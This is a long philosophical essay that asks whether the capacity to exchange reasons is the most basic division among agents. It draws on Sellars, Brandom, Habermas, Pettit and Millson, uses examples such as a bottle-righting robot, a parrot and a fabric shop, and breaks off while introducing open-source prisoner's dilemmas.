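# Discursive and Non-Discursive Agents: Is the Ability to Give and Take Reasons the Most Basic Division among Decision-Makers?

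## The claim that agents divide by whether they can exchange reasons

A discursive agent can give reasons for what it believes and does, ask others for theirs, and revise its beliefs or plans because of the answers. Most adult humans are discursive agents. Cats and chess programs seem not to be, and philosophers disagree about small children, companies and chatbots. Philosophers from Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s through Donald Davidson, Jürgen Habermas and Robert Brandom to Philip Pettit have treated this ability, called discursivity, as special. On the boldest reading, discursivity divides agents more deeply than intelligence, planning or consciousness does, and an agent that lacks it cannot compensate by reporting accurately on itself or letting others inspect how it works.

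Whether this claim is true depends a good deal on what "agent", "reason" and "deeply" mean, and philosophers use each in more than one way.

### From a robot on a table to a discursive agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) introduces agency with a small robot that moves about a table top and sets fallen cylinders upright. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) returns to the robot, now placed among glasses, cups and bottles. Its receptors scan the table continually. When a bottle lies on its side, the robot rolls over to it, adjusts its grip to the bottle's size and shape, and levers it up. A sunflower also moves reliably towards an end of a kind, since it turns to follow the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent because it copes only with the changing angle of the light. The robot pursues its one goal across many situations, and it can do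 so only because something inside it changes with each situation and then controls what it does.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, puts much the same idea as three conditions. An agent has states that represent how things are, it has states that encode how it would like things to be, and it can act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals and in line with its representations. An agent that meets these conditions can still fail. Bad light may mislead the robot about where a bottle lies, or the robot may find the bottle and then knock it to the floor. Pettit counts the first as a failure of epistemic rationality and the second as a failure of practical rationality, so even this machine can be more or less rational in a modest sense.

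List's conditions for agency are fairly weak, and some philosophers would require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception, which owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Davidson, ties agency to intentional action, and intentional action to acting for a reason. Davidson also held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. If he was right, neither the robot nor a cat is an agent in the standard sense, and the question of how agents divide largely disappears, because almost no non-discursive agents remain. Other philosophers require less than List does and allow a "minimal agency" that needs no representations. List's conditions suit the question because they admit both discursive and non-discursive candidates and assume little about how the two differ.

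The robot is already reason-responsive in the thin sense that its behaviour changes as the relevant considerations change. If someone stands the bottle up by hand, the robot turns to the next one. What would make it discursive? Suppose an engineer fits a loudspeaker that announces "bottle on its side, left edge". This announcement is a report, an output that reliably carries information about the world or the agent's own state. Suppose the engineer also publishes the code and replaces the casing with glass. The robot now has transparency, meaning that others can inspect its inner workings. The engineer then adds a button marked "Why?" that plays the sentence "because it was lying down", which is true and names what set the robot moving.

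Then someone at the table objects that this bottle is wine and should lie flat so that the cork stays wet. The robot as it stands cannot respond to the objection. The engineer could program an exception for wine, or add a microphone so that the robot stops when it hears the word "leave". Either way, its behaviour would change after somebody spoke, but the robot would not be responding to the point about the cork. The word "leave" would also stop it from lifting a bottle of lemonade. A discursive agent would treat the point about the cork as a reason against lifting the bottle, weigh it against the reasons in favour, and either drop the plan because of it or answer the objection, for example by pointing out that this bottle has a screw cap. It could also ask the objector how she knows that it is wine.

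Nobody can answer every challenge, and an agent need not do so to be discursive. *Communication Breakdown?*, Kibble's survey of theories of rationality in philosophy and artificial intelligence, describes someone who says that it is five o'clock and that he is in a hurry to finish a paper. Demanding proof would only annoy him, and Brandom makes the point that doubts, too, sometimes need justifying. Kibble also discusses a harder example from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, in which aliens beam a man to another galaxy and back while nobody is looking. Steinhoff argues that the man has excellent grounds for believing in aliens but no means of justifying the belief to anyone else. Kibble replies that the man would do better to suspect a vivid dream. This reply does not cover ordinary cases, such as a man who knows he spent last night alone at home but cannot prove it. He can still say how he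 knows, and take seriously a film that seems to show him elsewhere.

### Three kinds of reason and a carton of milk

A woman pours a carton of milk down the sink because the milk has gone sour. The sourness is a normative reason for her action, meaning that it counts in favour of it. It is also her motivating reason, the consideration in light of which she acts. The two coincide here, which is why we can use the one word "reason" for both in everyday talk.

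Now suppose that she has misread the date and the milk is fresh. On the most common view, there is no longer a normative reason to pour it away. Her motivating reason is still that, as she sees it, the milk is off. The fact that she believes this explains her action, and the fact that she left her glasses upstairs helps explain her belief. Both facts are explanatory reasons because they help explain what she did, even though the missing glasses don't count in favour of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes the same distinctions using Othello, who kills Desdemona. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, his belief that she was unfaithful explains the killing, and nothing justifies it.

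Jonathan Dancy, on whom the encyclopedia draws, holds that there is one notion of a reason, which people use to answer different questions, rather than three sorts of object. For example, a government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce obesity in children, but introduce it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Whether the tax is a good idea and why the government introduced it are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other.

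For the dispute about agents, it matters whether an exchange of reasons addresses why an action happened or whether it is justified. Everything the robot does has explanatory reasons, and so does everything a river does. When the woman's husband looks at the carton and says "that's good until the nineteenth", he is removing the justification for what she is doing, not explaining what went on in her head. If she accepts what he says, she stops pouring. If she had answered "I haven't got my glasses on", she would have explained herself, and perhaps excused herself, without defending the action.

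Philosophers disagree about whether her mistake left her with a normative reason. Objectivists think that only the facts count. Perspectivists think that a reasonable belief can supply a normative reason even when it is false, and they often cite Bernard Williams's example of a man who orders a gin and tonic and is unknowingly given petrol. On both views, the husband's remark serves a purpose by telling her a fact she didn't know. Objectivists would say it shows her that she never had a reason to pour the milk away, while perspectivists would say she had one until the remark changed her perspective.

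Reasons can also conflict. Someone may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass a guest. Philosophers call such reasons *pro tanto*, meaning that each has some weight but can be outweighed. Much real argument is about how to weigh reasons that nobody denies, so an agent that could exchange true statements with others but not compare their weight as reasons would not be discursive.

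### Piecing the claim together

The claim seems to have no canonical text. Kibble comes closest to stating it, using "discursive rationality" for the approach that picks out agents able to give reasons for their actions and ask other agents for reasons, but does not say that this is the deepest division among agents. As reconstructed here, the claim is that among systems that represent the world and pursue goals, the deepest division is between those that can exchange reasons and those that cannot. An agent that cannot exchange reasons would have to become a different kind of agent to do so, and more intelligence, longer plans, richer experience, better reports or a more open design would not be enough. Each of the five philosophers supplies part of this claim, but it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of them.

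The claim starts from Sellars, who argues in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify and are able to justify what they say, rather than to describe it empirically. This supports the idea that registering the world accurately, as the robot's receptors do, differs from knowing.

Brandom, who builds on Sellars, distinguishes sentience, the capacity to be awake and to feel, from sapience, which he takes to consist in making claims and answering for them. A speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment, which makes her answerable for the claim and for what follows from it. She may also have an entitlement to the claim, which she can lose to a good challenge and regain by giving a good reason. In Brandom's account, each party keeps score of both commitments and entitlements. His distinction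 between sentience and sapience is the main support for ranking discursivity above consciousness.

As Kibble presents it, Davidson argues that an agent cannot hold even one belief without holding many others and being able to draw inferences among them. Since only a language user can show evidence of this, Davidson concludes that only communicators are rational. This would make the division between agents very basic, but it is a division by language use rather than by the ability to argue. Kibble therefore has to add that a language user of this kind would arguably also need to be able to argue, a step Davidson does not explicitly take.

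Habermas separates action that aims at success from action that aims at agreement. A strategic speaker wants to bring about some effect in the hearer, who need not know the speaker's aim. A communicative speaker wants to reach an understanding with the hearer, and is ready to defend what he says and take the reply seriously. On Kibble's account of Habermas, every communicative utterance carries three claims that the hearer may challenge: that what it says or takes for granted is true, that the speaker is truthful, and that the utterance is appropriate under the norms in force. If a man asks the student upstairs to turn her music down, she may answer that the noise is coming from next door, that he doesn't really mind the music and only wants to annoy her, or that it is three in the afternoon and he has no business asking. If he instead spoke strategically and told her, falsely, that the landlord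 was on the stairs, the music might stop sooner, but only if she didn't detect the lie.

Habermas's distinction counts against the idea that giving reasons is just an advanced technique for getting one's way, which a good enough planner would eventually learn. It gives less support to the claim that this division between agents is the deepest. In later work, Habermas recognises three roots of rationality: knowledge of facts, the purposeful choice of means, and the ability to raise and defend claims in discussion. According to Kibble, he considers them equally fundamental.

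The last part of the claim comes from Pettit, who separates personal from non-personal agents and calls an agent "conversable" if others can reason with it and hold it to its word. An ant colony, he argues, pursues goals much as a single animal does, through behaviour over which the ants have no discretion. A human group that acts as an agent needs members who knowingly go along with it and a voice that speaks for it, and this makes it able to make and honour commitments. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds it puzzling how such groups form, since the individuals must first undertake to reason together, and that seems to be something only an agent could do. The puzzle does not affect Pettit's contrast between colony and group. His part of the claim concerns the terms on which others can deal with an agent, not what its states mean or whether it knows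 anything.

### What "most basic" could mean

The five are talking about different things, so the claim can be true in one sense and false in another. It has at least four distinct senses.

A division might be basic for explanation, in that it accounts for more of the other differences between agents than any rival does. Knowing that an animal is a mammal lets you infer a great deal else about it, and discursivity might be like that for agents, with promises, law and science all following from it. Another property that accounted for the same differences as well or better would count against this, and planning is an obvious candidate. Kibble takes from a leading AI textbook a series of agents that begins with the reflex agent, which follows if-then rules. Later agents add, in turn, an inner model of the world, goals, and a measure of how good each way of reaching a goal would be, so that a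 self-driving car can weigh the fastest route against the one that burns least fuel. Each addition changes what the agent can get done, but Kibble notes that the specifications for the goal-seeking and utility-maximising agents include no ability to reflect on what they or others say. So a lot of the variety among agents has nothing to do with discursivity. Language in general and the capacity to reflect on one's own desires are rivals too.

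The division might instead be basic for meaning, because it decides what an agent's states mean, or whether they mean anything. On this view, the robot's inner state is about a bottle only because it gets that meaning from its makers, who know what follows from something's being a bottle. Sellars, Davidson and Brandom give this version of the claim most of its support. A creature without language would be evidence against it if the creature's behaviour made good sense only on the assumption that it had beliefs and desires with a definite content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that ascribing such states to an animal can be justified when they best explain its behaviour. It also reports Kim Sterelny's warning that a drive, which need not represent anything, sometimes explains the behaviour as well as a desire would. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, starts from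 action and argues that even if knowledge requires concepts, it does not follow that reasons do. Hurley holds that only a philosopher who treats all reasons as reasons for belief will think it follows. An animal might then act for a reason that it could never give to anyone.

The division might instead be basic to how others deal with an agent. They can argue with a discursive agent, but they can only predict, reward or restrain any other kind. People also predict, reward and restrain each other, so the claim has to be that argument is an additional option that nothing else can replace. Two findings would count against this. One is a pair of agents that reach agreements and can rely on them without exchanging reasons. The other is an agent that constantly talks in terms of reasons but responds only to incentives.

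Lastly, the division might determine whether anyone can hold the agent responsible. List regards moral agency as more demanding than the three conditions that the robot meets, and he credits adult humans with a capacity for normative reasoning as well as more mundane capacities. Pettit, too, connects responsibility with being able to justify or at least excuse what one does. An agent that people rightly hold responsible although it cannot exchange reasons would refute the claim in this sense. An agent that can exchange reasons but is not responsible would only weaken it, by showing that the ability is not sufficient for responsibility, though it may still be necessary. Such agents are easy to find. A six-year-old who argues well about bedtime gives reasons, asks for them and sometimes gives way to them, but few legal systems would hold him responsible for a crime.

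### Why reports and openness might seem to be enough

People want one another's reasons largely to learn what an agent will do next, whether it has its facts right, and where to step in if it does not. A good report provides this information, and full transparency provides it even to someone who distrusts the report. The robot in its glass case therefore does better here than the woman at the sink. Anyone who can read its code can tell why it moved, what it will do about the next bottle and which line to change, while she may never realise that her glasses had anything to do with the milk. If exchanging reasons is only a slow and unreliable way of passing on such information, then agents need it only because they cannot see into each other, and better instruments would make it unnecessary. Defenders of the claim have to say what exchanging reasons adds once all this information is available.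 Their best reply is that the woman can correct herself when she hears the right date, and owes her husband an answer if she goes on pouring, whereas somebody else has to correct the robot, and it owes nobody anything.

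## A parrot and a speaker who both say "red"

Brandom's favourite example of an accurate report that is not a claim is a parrot trained to make the noise "That's red" when it sees red things, as reliably as a person with good eyesight would. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that Brandom often introduces his view by asking how this bird differs from "a human reporter who makes the same noise under the same circumstances". The two are equally accurate, so accuracy can't be the difference.

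In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom says the parrot and the speaker share a "reliable differential responsive disposition", meaning that both respond dependably in one way to red things and in another way to everything else. This disposition is one of two layers in Sellars's account of observation, and many other things have it too. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom points out that a chunk of iron sorts its surroundings into wet and dry by rusting or not rusting, and that a thermostat sorts temperatures. He adds that saying the human is aware of the red thing and the parrot is not explains little, since we would still need to know what that awareness consists in.

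The other layer is what the observer can do with the word. For Sellars, understanding "red" means knowing in practice what a thing's being red implies and what implies it. Someone who calls a ball red will agree that it is coloured, refuse to call it green as well, and accept "it's scarlet" as enough to show that it is red. If asked how she knows, she can say that she is looking straight at it in good light. The parrot may squawk "That's green" at the same ball a moment later without having any claim to withdraw. The human's word can serve as a reason for other claims and can itself need a reason, and Brandom holds that this is what makes it a claim. It follows that nobody can have just one concept, and that a creature whose entire language consisted of reports that implied nothing would have no concepts.

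The parrot's noise can still be useful to other people. A colour-blind man could use it to choose ripe tomatoes, inferring the colour from the squawk as he infers the temperature from a thermometer, but all of the reasoning would be his. If his wife doubts that the tomatoes are ripe, he has to argue that the bird is usually right, whereas if a friend had picked them out, he could say "ask her, she looked". *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (Brandom 2015) makes being able to refer a challenge back to the speaker part of what an assertion is. Someone who asserts something licenses others to repeat it on her authority, and she takes on the job of defending it if they are challenged.

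### How speakers keep score

Brandom treats conversation as a game in which players keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. To keep score, they need to recognise three relations between claims.

One claim can commit a speaker to another. If all the yachts in the harbour are sloops, then anyone who says that the *John B.* is in the harbour is committed to its being a sloop, whether she knows it or not. One claim can also entitle a speaker to another without committing her to it. A red sky at sunset entitles a sailor to expect fine weather, but if the barometer is falling he also has a reason to expect a storm, and he can't sensibly expect both. Brandom calls two claims incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A man who says that he will work in his office all day tomorrow, and also that he will drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon,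 has committed himself to both claims but is entitled to neither.

It matters that he really has taken on both commitments. If a belief were just a state that causes certain behaviour, it would be hard to see how anyone could hold two incompatible beliefs, since nobody can behave in both ways at once. Brandom thinks his account avoids this difficulty because people can make incompatible claims just as they can make incompatible promises. He describes a microbiologist who concludes from a patient's symptoms that an infection is *E. coli*, which should not hold a violet stain, and then sees the slide turn purple. She had good grounds for each belief, but because they conflict, she is now entitled to neither. The rules of the game require her to revise her commitments, but she has to work out for herself whether to suspect the stain, the symptoms or what she was told about the patient's exposure.

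When a speaker makes an assertion, each listener updates the score in a fixed order. He first adds to her commitments whatever he thinks the assertion commits her to, then adds to her entitlements whatever he thinks it supports. Finally, he removes her entitlement to any claim that is incompatible with one of her commitments. Since each listener relies on his own view of what follows from what, two listeners can keep different scores for the same speaker. If she says that the *John B.* is a yacht, a listener who believes that half the yachts are ketches will not take her to be committed to the claim that it is a sloop.

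Listeners presume that a competent speaker is entitled to what she says, so the man hurrying to finish his paper does not have to prove that it is five o'clock. The presumption ends when somebody with equal standing asserts something incompatible. If the speaker then fails to defend her claim, she is still committed to it, but others can no longer repeat it on her authority.

### A red cloth under an orange lamp

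Ann and Ben are in a dim fabric shop. Ann holds up a length of cloth and says it is red. Ben points out that the lamp is orange and says a purple cloth would look red under it. Ann takes the cloth to the street door, looks at it in daylight and says it still looks red. Ben agrees that it is red.

The table shows the scores the shopkeeper might keep for both speakers if she accepts Ben's remark about the lamp and trusts both customers' eyesight in daylight. "Lamp" stands for that whole remark.

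| After this move | Ann is committed to | Ann is entitled to | Ben is committed to | Ben is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann says that the cloth is red | red, coloured | red, coloured (by default) | nothing yet | red, coloured (on Ann's word) |
| Ben objects that the lamp is orange | red, coloured | coloured, lamp (on Ben's word) | lamp | coloured, lamp |
| Ann reports that it looks red in daylight | red, coloured, looks red in daylight | all of these, and lamp | lamp | lamp, and everything Ann is committed to |
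| Ben agrees that the cloth is red | red, coloured, looks red in daylight | all of these, and lamp | lamp, red, coloured | all of these, and looks red in daylight |

Ann loses none of her commitments, because she never takes anything back. She does temporarily lose her entitlement to "red", and Ben loses the right to repeat it on her word. She keeps her entitlement to "coloured", since the cloth would be coloured even if it were purple. Ben questions how she could tell that the cloth is red, but he never says that it isn't, and it could be a red cloth under an orange lamp. Brandom mentions a similar case, in which he regards someone as a generally reliable reporter of red things but doesn't accept one report because he knows something about the lighting that she does not.

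A trainer could teach the parrot to keep quiet under orange lamps. But Ben only has to mention the lamp to Ann once, and she can apply the point to the next cloth, or to a photograph taken in the shop last week.

The third row may be harder for Brandom than it looks. Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, argues that the account lets a speaker lose entitlement as she learns more but does not let her recover it. In his example, we conclude that a bird called Tweety can fly, withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, and reinstate it on learning that Tweety has a jetpack. The problem may come from the scoring rules. If being a penguin is incompatible with being able to fly, then a commitment to "Tweety is a penguin" removes the entitlement to "Tweety can fly" for as long as Tweety is a penguin, even with a jetpack. Ann's case is easier, because an orange lamp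 is compatible with a red cloth and only spoils one way of telling the colour. But people often reinstate conclusions they have withdrawn, and an account of ordinary reasoning needs to allow for that.

### What "red" excludes, and what it implies

Brandom uses incompatibility to define a strict kind of entailment, in which *p* entails *q* if everything incompatible with *q* is incompatible with *p*. In his example, being a mammal entails being a vertebrate because whatever rules out being a vertebrate, such as being a squid, also rules out being a mammal. The relation also covers cases that are not actual, so if his pet octopus were a mammal, she would be a vertebrate.

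To test the definition on the cloth, let *p* be "it is red" and *q* "it is coloured". Being as clear as window glass is incompatible with being coloured and also with being red. Anything else that rules out being coloured also rules out being red, so "red" entails "coloured". "Coloured" does not entail "red", because being green all over is incompatible with being red but not with being coloured. Both results are correct, and the definition gives them without mentioning truth or what the words refer to.

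The definition works, however, only if the language has enough contrasting words. In a language whose only colour words are "red", "coloured" and "colourless", both "red" and "coloured" are incompatible only with "colourless", so by the definition each entails the other. Yet speakers might call grass "coloured" and never call it "red". If we remove "colourless", nothing is incompatible with "coloured", so every sentence entails it, including "it is Tuesday". The definition also can't replace the layer that the parrot has, since only these speakers' responses to grass and blood show that "red" and "coloured" differ.

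Brandom also argues that a speaker who makes a claim is committed to whatever it entails in this way. Every good objection to "the cloth is coloured" is also an objection to "the cloth is red", so Ann can't defend "red" against every objection unless she can defend "coloured" too. When she lets Ben repeat "red" on her authority, she also becomes responsible for answering anyone who tells him that the cloth has no colour, even if the claim that it is coloured never crosses her mind.

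Ulf Hlobil and Brandom give a more flexible account of implication in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2025). In a review of the book, Horty (2026) describes Brandom's approach as combining inferentialism and expressivism. Inferentialism is the view that words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. Expressivism, here, is the view that logical words such as "if" and "not" let people state what they could previously only do.

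In the book, premises imply a conclusion when commitment to accepting the premises rules out entitlement to rejecting the conclusion. Premises are incompatible with a claim when commitment to accepting them rules out entitlement to accepting it. Once Ann has accepted that the cloth is red, she can't properly reject "it is coloured" or accept "it is green". Hlobil and Brandom take the basic idea from the logician Greg Restall, who explains logical consequence in terms of which combinations of assertion and denial are out of bounds. The definition requires Ann only to refrain from rejecting the consequences of what she says, not to accept them all.

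Hlobil and Brandom allow that adding a premise can make a good implication bad. "It looks red" implies "it is red", but not once "the lamp is orange" is added. If "it looks red in daylight too" is then added as well, the implication is good again. Likewise, "Tweety is a bird" supports "Tweety can fly", adding "Tweety is a penguin" removes that support, and adding "Tweety has a jetpack" restores it. Hlobil and Brandom treat each set of premises separately, so they don't need a rule for withdrawing an entitlement and then restoring it. The older definition cannot allow such reversals if, as people usually assume, incompatible claims stay incompatible whatever else turns out to be true. This isn't a problem for the inference from "red" to "coloured", because nothing more we learn about a red cloth could make it colourless. But further information can defeat most everyday reasons, as it can when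 we judge a cloth's colour by how it looks under a lamp.

According to the book, a sentence's meaning depends on which good implications it contributes to, as a premise or as a conclusion, and on what could be added to them without making them bad. So part of understanding talk about colour is knowing that orange lamps affect how red things look and that the day of the week does not. On this account, rejection is also as basic as acceptance. The parrot says nothing when it sees grass, which is different from denying that the grass is red.

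### Why some rules must go unstated

Nobody gave Ann a rulebook for "red", and stated rules alone could not have taught her to use the word correctly. Given the rule "call a thing red if it matches this swatch", she would still need to know what counts as a match. If a second rule required her to compare the two in daylight, she would need to know whether dusk counts as daylight. She can apply each rule correctly or incorrectly, and if applying it correctly always required another stated rule, she could never begin. Brandom takes this regress from Ludwig Wittgenstein, and concludes in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that stated rules depend on norms that people follow in practice without stating them.

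Lewis Carroll found the same trouble in logic, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise that Brandom mentions. In a version about colours, the tortoise grants that the cloth is red, and that if it is red then it is coloured, but won't conclude that it is coloured until Achilles writes down a further premise, that the conclusion follows from the first two. Achilles writes it down, and the tortoise asks for another. However many premises there are, somebody eventually has to draw the conclusion. Partly for this reason, Sellars rejected as a "dogma" the idea that anyone who infers wet streets from rain relies on the unstated premise "if it is raining, the streets will be wet". In his view the inference is good because of what "rain", "street" and "wet" mean, and being prepared to make it is part of understanding those words. He called such inferences material inferences.

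Equating correct use with what people regularly do would avoid the regress, but it would also mean that a mistake everyone made was not a mistake. Any stretch of past behaviour also fits many different patterns. Everyone who has called red things "red" up to now has also followed the pattern of calling things "red" if they are red before next Thursday or green after it. Brandom instead looks for the norms in how people treat one another's moves. On his view, as Millson (2014) describes it in *How to Ask a Question in the Space of Reasons*, participants hold one another responsible by being disposed to sanction what others do, positively or negatively. The sanction may be as mild as no longer taking someone's word about colours. People can also sanction wrongly, so Brandom does not equate what is correct with whatever goes unpunished, and his account does not explain norms in terms of behaviour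 alone.

If the argument is right, a player doesn't need to know any logic or be able to state any rule. Millson explains how logical words could come later. People who already treat the step from "red" to "coloured" as a good one can learn to say "if it is red, it is coloured", and then they can discuss the step as well as take it. But the argument does require a player to treat moves as right or wrong, including moves that others make. The parrot never corrects the trainer who corrects it. Even if the shopkeeper pretended to hold the bird to its word, it would not be keeping score of her or of anyone else. Millson remarks that when his one-year-old daughter makes the sounds of "Hazel has chickenpox", she isn't asserting anything, though he would be if he said it. It is harder to say whether a chatbot that corrects its users is keeping score or only producing the words of someone who does.

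The regress argument shows that reasoning rests on practical know-how, but not that only those who make claims can have unstated norms. A dance class can correct a beginner's footwork with nudges and frowns, though a dance step isn't true or false and doesn't entail anything. To get from know-how to claims, Brandom still needs the inferences and incompatibilities that make "red" differ from a dance step.

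### When two speakers simply contradict each other

Brandom tries to build the game of giving and asking for reasons from assertions alone. In his simplest version, a player challenges a claim by asserting something incompatible with it. Millson argues in *Queries and Assertions in Minimally Discursive Practices* that such a game would stall before anyone gave a reason.

Suppose Jim, Susan and Emma can only make assertions. Jim asserts that whales are cold-blooded, Susan asserts that whales are mammals, and Emma keeps score. Emma has to presume that Jim and Susan are each entitled to their assertions. But incompatibility is symmetrical, so Jim's claim counts against Susan's as much as hers counts against his. If both are legitimate challenges, each suspends the other's entitlement, and a claim without entitlement is no longer a legitimate challenge. So neither Jim nor Susan is obliged to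 give a reason. Millson calls this "justificatory stalemate". He traces it to five assumptions that can't all be true: that only incompatible assertions can serve as challenges, that incompatibility is symmetrical, that challenges are themselves open to challenge, that a legitimate challenge suspends the challenged speaker's entitlement, and that it obliges her to justify what she said.

Millson gives up the assumption about assertions and adds questions such as "How do you know?" to the game. Such a question is compatible with the claim it is about, so Susan still has the right to ask Jim how he knows after he says that whales are cold-blooded. Her question suspends his entitlement to the claim and obliges him to answer, and he can't answer by repeating himself. He can object to the question by showing that he never made the claim or that Susan believes it herself. Questions in turn depend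 on assertions, because somebody has to be able to answer them. Millson allows that some answers need no words. If asked where the remote control is, a person can lift the sofa cushion, and Ann did something similar when she carried the cloth to the door.

The obvious reply on Brandom's behalf is that Susan or Jim could volunteer a reason. If Susan added that whales suckle their young, Emma would give her claim more standing than Jim's, and Jim would have to respond. Millson considers this reply ad hoc because the rules permit Susan to offer a reason but do not oblige her to. This criticism seems fair as far as it goes. Susan will often want to offer a reason so that Emma believes her, but that does not oblige her to, and Brandom's account of assertion is supposed to supply an obligation.

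The exchange in the fabric shop suggests a better reply. Ben's remark about the lamp was an assertion compatible with what Ann had said, yet it removed her entitlement to "red" and he lost nothing by making it. Players who can only assert can therefore escape the stalemate when one of them knows something about how the other reached her view, provided that the rules count such a remark as a challenge. Millson has shown that flat contradiction doesn't produce a demand for reasons, but not that assertions never can. But if Susan has no idea where Jim got his view of whales, she can't make a remark like Ben's and can only ask. People who want to learn something from each other are often in her position.

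So there is good reason to include asking for reasons, as well as giving them, in the definition of a discursive agent. It is less clear that every such agent has to ask. The stalemate shows that someone in the practice must be able to ask, but a witness who answers every question and never asks one might still count as a discursive agent. Millson draws the stronger conclusion that any agent who can assert must also be able to ask questions.

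### Is it enough to track red things?

Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor explain meaning differently. On their view, which Millson calls "informational semantics", a state in someone's head means *red* because red things cause it in a lawlike way, given some further conditions about what would happen in other circumstances or about how the state evolved. If this is right, the parrot already has a state that means something like *red*. To become a speaker like Ann, it would need many more such states and many more connections between them, but nothing of a new kind.

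Brandom's rusting iron is a problem only for the crudest version of this theory. Iron responds reliably to water by rusting, but nobody thinks that rust means *wet*. A tracking theorist can exclude the iron and still include the parrot by requiring that the state guide behaviour and that it have acquired this role through learning or evolution.

Mistakes look like a harder problem for the tracking theory. The parrot will also squawk "That's red" at a purple cloth under the orange lamp. If the squawk means whatever reliably sets it off, it means *red, or purple under an orange lamp*, and the parrot hasn't made a mistake. Tracking theorists have worked on this problem for decades. Dretske's answer, roughly, is that a state means what training or evolution gave it the function of indicating, and the trainer rewarded the parrot for picking out red things. Fodor appeals to a one-way dependence.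 Purple cloths under orange lamps set off the squawk only because red things do, but red things would still set it off even if purple ones stopped. Philosophers still argue over whether either answer works in every case, but both give a sense in which the parrot is wrong about the purple cloth, and neither appeals to reasons. This counts in favour of the tracking theory, because Brandom's view can make it seem that only someone who answers to others could get anything wrong.

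The parrot's noise also tracks both red surfaces and the things that vary with them in normal lighting, namely the light they reflect and the stimulation of the bird's own eye. Ann's word is about the cloth, as her inferences show. She expects the cloth to look red outdoors, and she doesn't conclude that anything is odd about her eyes. The tracking theorist can try to single out the cloth by giving the parrot more dispositions, so that it expects the same colour in a new light and falls silent on learning that the lamp is orange. But each added disposition brings the parrot closer to making inferences.

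A trainer could bring the parrot closer to the speaker by teaching it to say "coloured" after "red", and to shriek when anyone calls a red thing green. Sellars considered the suggestion that some apparent reasoning is only association with "stolen 'therefores'" added, and that seems to describe this parrot. It produces the right words in the right order, but it doesn't treat the step from "red" to "coloured" as one that it or anybody else could get wrong. The tracking theorist will answer that treating a step as right or wrong is also a matter of dispositions, such as hesitating, taking things back and objecting to what others say, and that a bird with enough of these dispositions would be a speaker.

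Brandom can accept this. He allows that someone could describe language use in terms of correct and incorrect moves and still hope eventually to explain correctness itself in naturalistic terms. If so, the parrot may lack only complexity, provided that the complexity is of one particular kind. The two sides would still disagree about what gives a state its meaning, but not necessarily about what a speaker is built from. The drawback for Brandom is that the boundary becomes blurred. He asks for mastery of "at least some" of a concept's inferential relations without saying how many, so a creature could presumably be a borderline case.

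Brandom also agrees that tracking is necessary. He holds that talk about the world needs reliable responses to the world to have empirical content, and a role in reasoning to have conceptual content. Tracking can occur without reasoning, as in the iron, and reasoning can occur without tracking, as in pure set theory, but a colour word needs both.

The tracking theory more easily explains how people who reason differently can mean the same thing. Fodor and Ernest Lepore use this point against theories like Brandom's. If the meaning of "water" depends on what a speaker infers from it, then Empedocles, who thought that water was an element, did not mean what a modern chemist means, and it is hard to see how the two could disagree. If both speakers' words track the same stuff, the problem disappears. Brandom's answer, as Millson presents it, relies on two ways of reporting what someone believes.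 Empedocles did not believe that H2O is an element, since he had never heard of H2O. But he did believe *of* H2O that it is an element. The second report uses our own words to pick out what he was talking about, so we can tell him (or his followers) that he was wrong about it. This explains how a scorekeeper can follow someone whose inferences differ from her own. Philosophers still dispute whether the two share a meaning or understand each other well without one.

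In their book, Hlobil and Brandom bring the two sides a little closer together. They define implications by commitment and entitlement, but argue that the same implications can also be defined by how the world could be. On this second definition, premises imply a conclusion if no possible state of the world makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The rule that nobody is entitled to call a thing red and deny that it is coloured then matches the fact that nothing can be red and colourless. This is not a tracking theory, because it does not mention causes. But if the two definitions match, it is harder to argue that the norms of conversation come first and that the content of "red" derives from them.

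The parrot example shows that an accurate report need not be a claim. The tracking theorist can agree, since he thinks the bird needs much more before it is a speaker. But the example does not show that exchanging reasons makes the difference, because the parrot lacks nearly everything else that Ann has, including the ability to draw conclusions on its own. A better test would be a creature that inferred "coloured" from "red", noticed when its beliefs conflicted and corrected them, but never answered to anyone. Brandom would deny that it had any commitments to correct, since nobody would be keeping score. A tracking theorist would consider such a creature possible, and some researchers think that certain animals come close.

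## Two programs that read each other's code, and a refused phone contract

The people around the table could inspect the robot in the glass case, but it could not inspect them. Game theorists have described a more symmetrical case, in which two programs each receive the other's complete source code before they act. Neither program can hide anything, and neither has to take the other's word. If transparency can ever replace the exchange of reasons, it should be able to do so here.

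### A prisoner's dilemma with open source code

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz imagines two programmers with spare disk space. Each writes a program that either opens the space to public use (cooperates) or keeps it private (defects). The programs choose once, at the same time. The table shows the payoffs, with the first programmer's number first.

| | Second program cooperates | Second program defects |
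|---|---|---|
| First program cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First program defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the second program does, the first programmer earns one point more if her own program defects, and the same goes for the second programmer. So both programs defect and each programmer gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both programs had cooperated.

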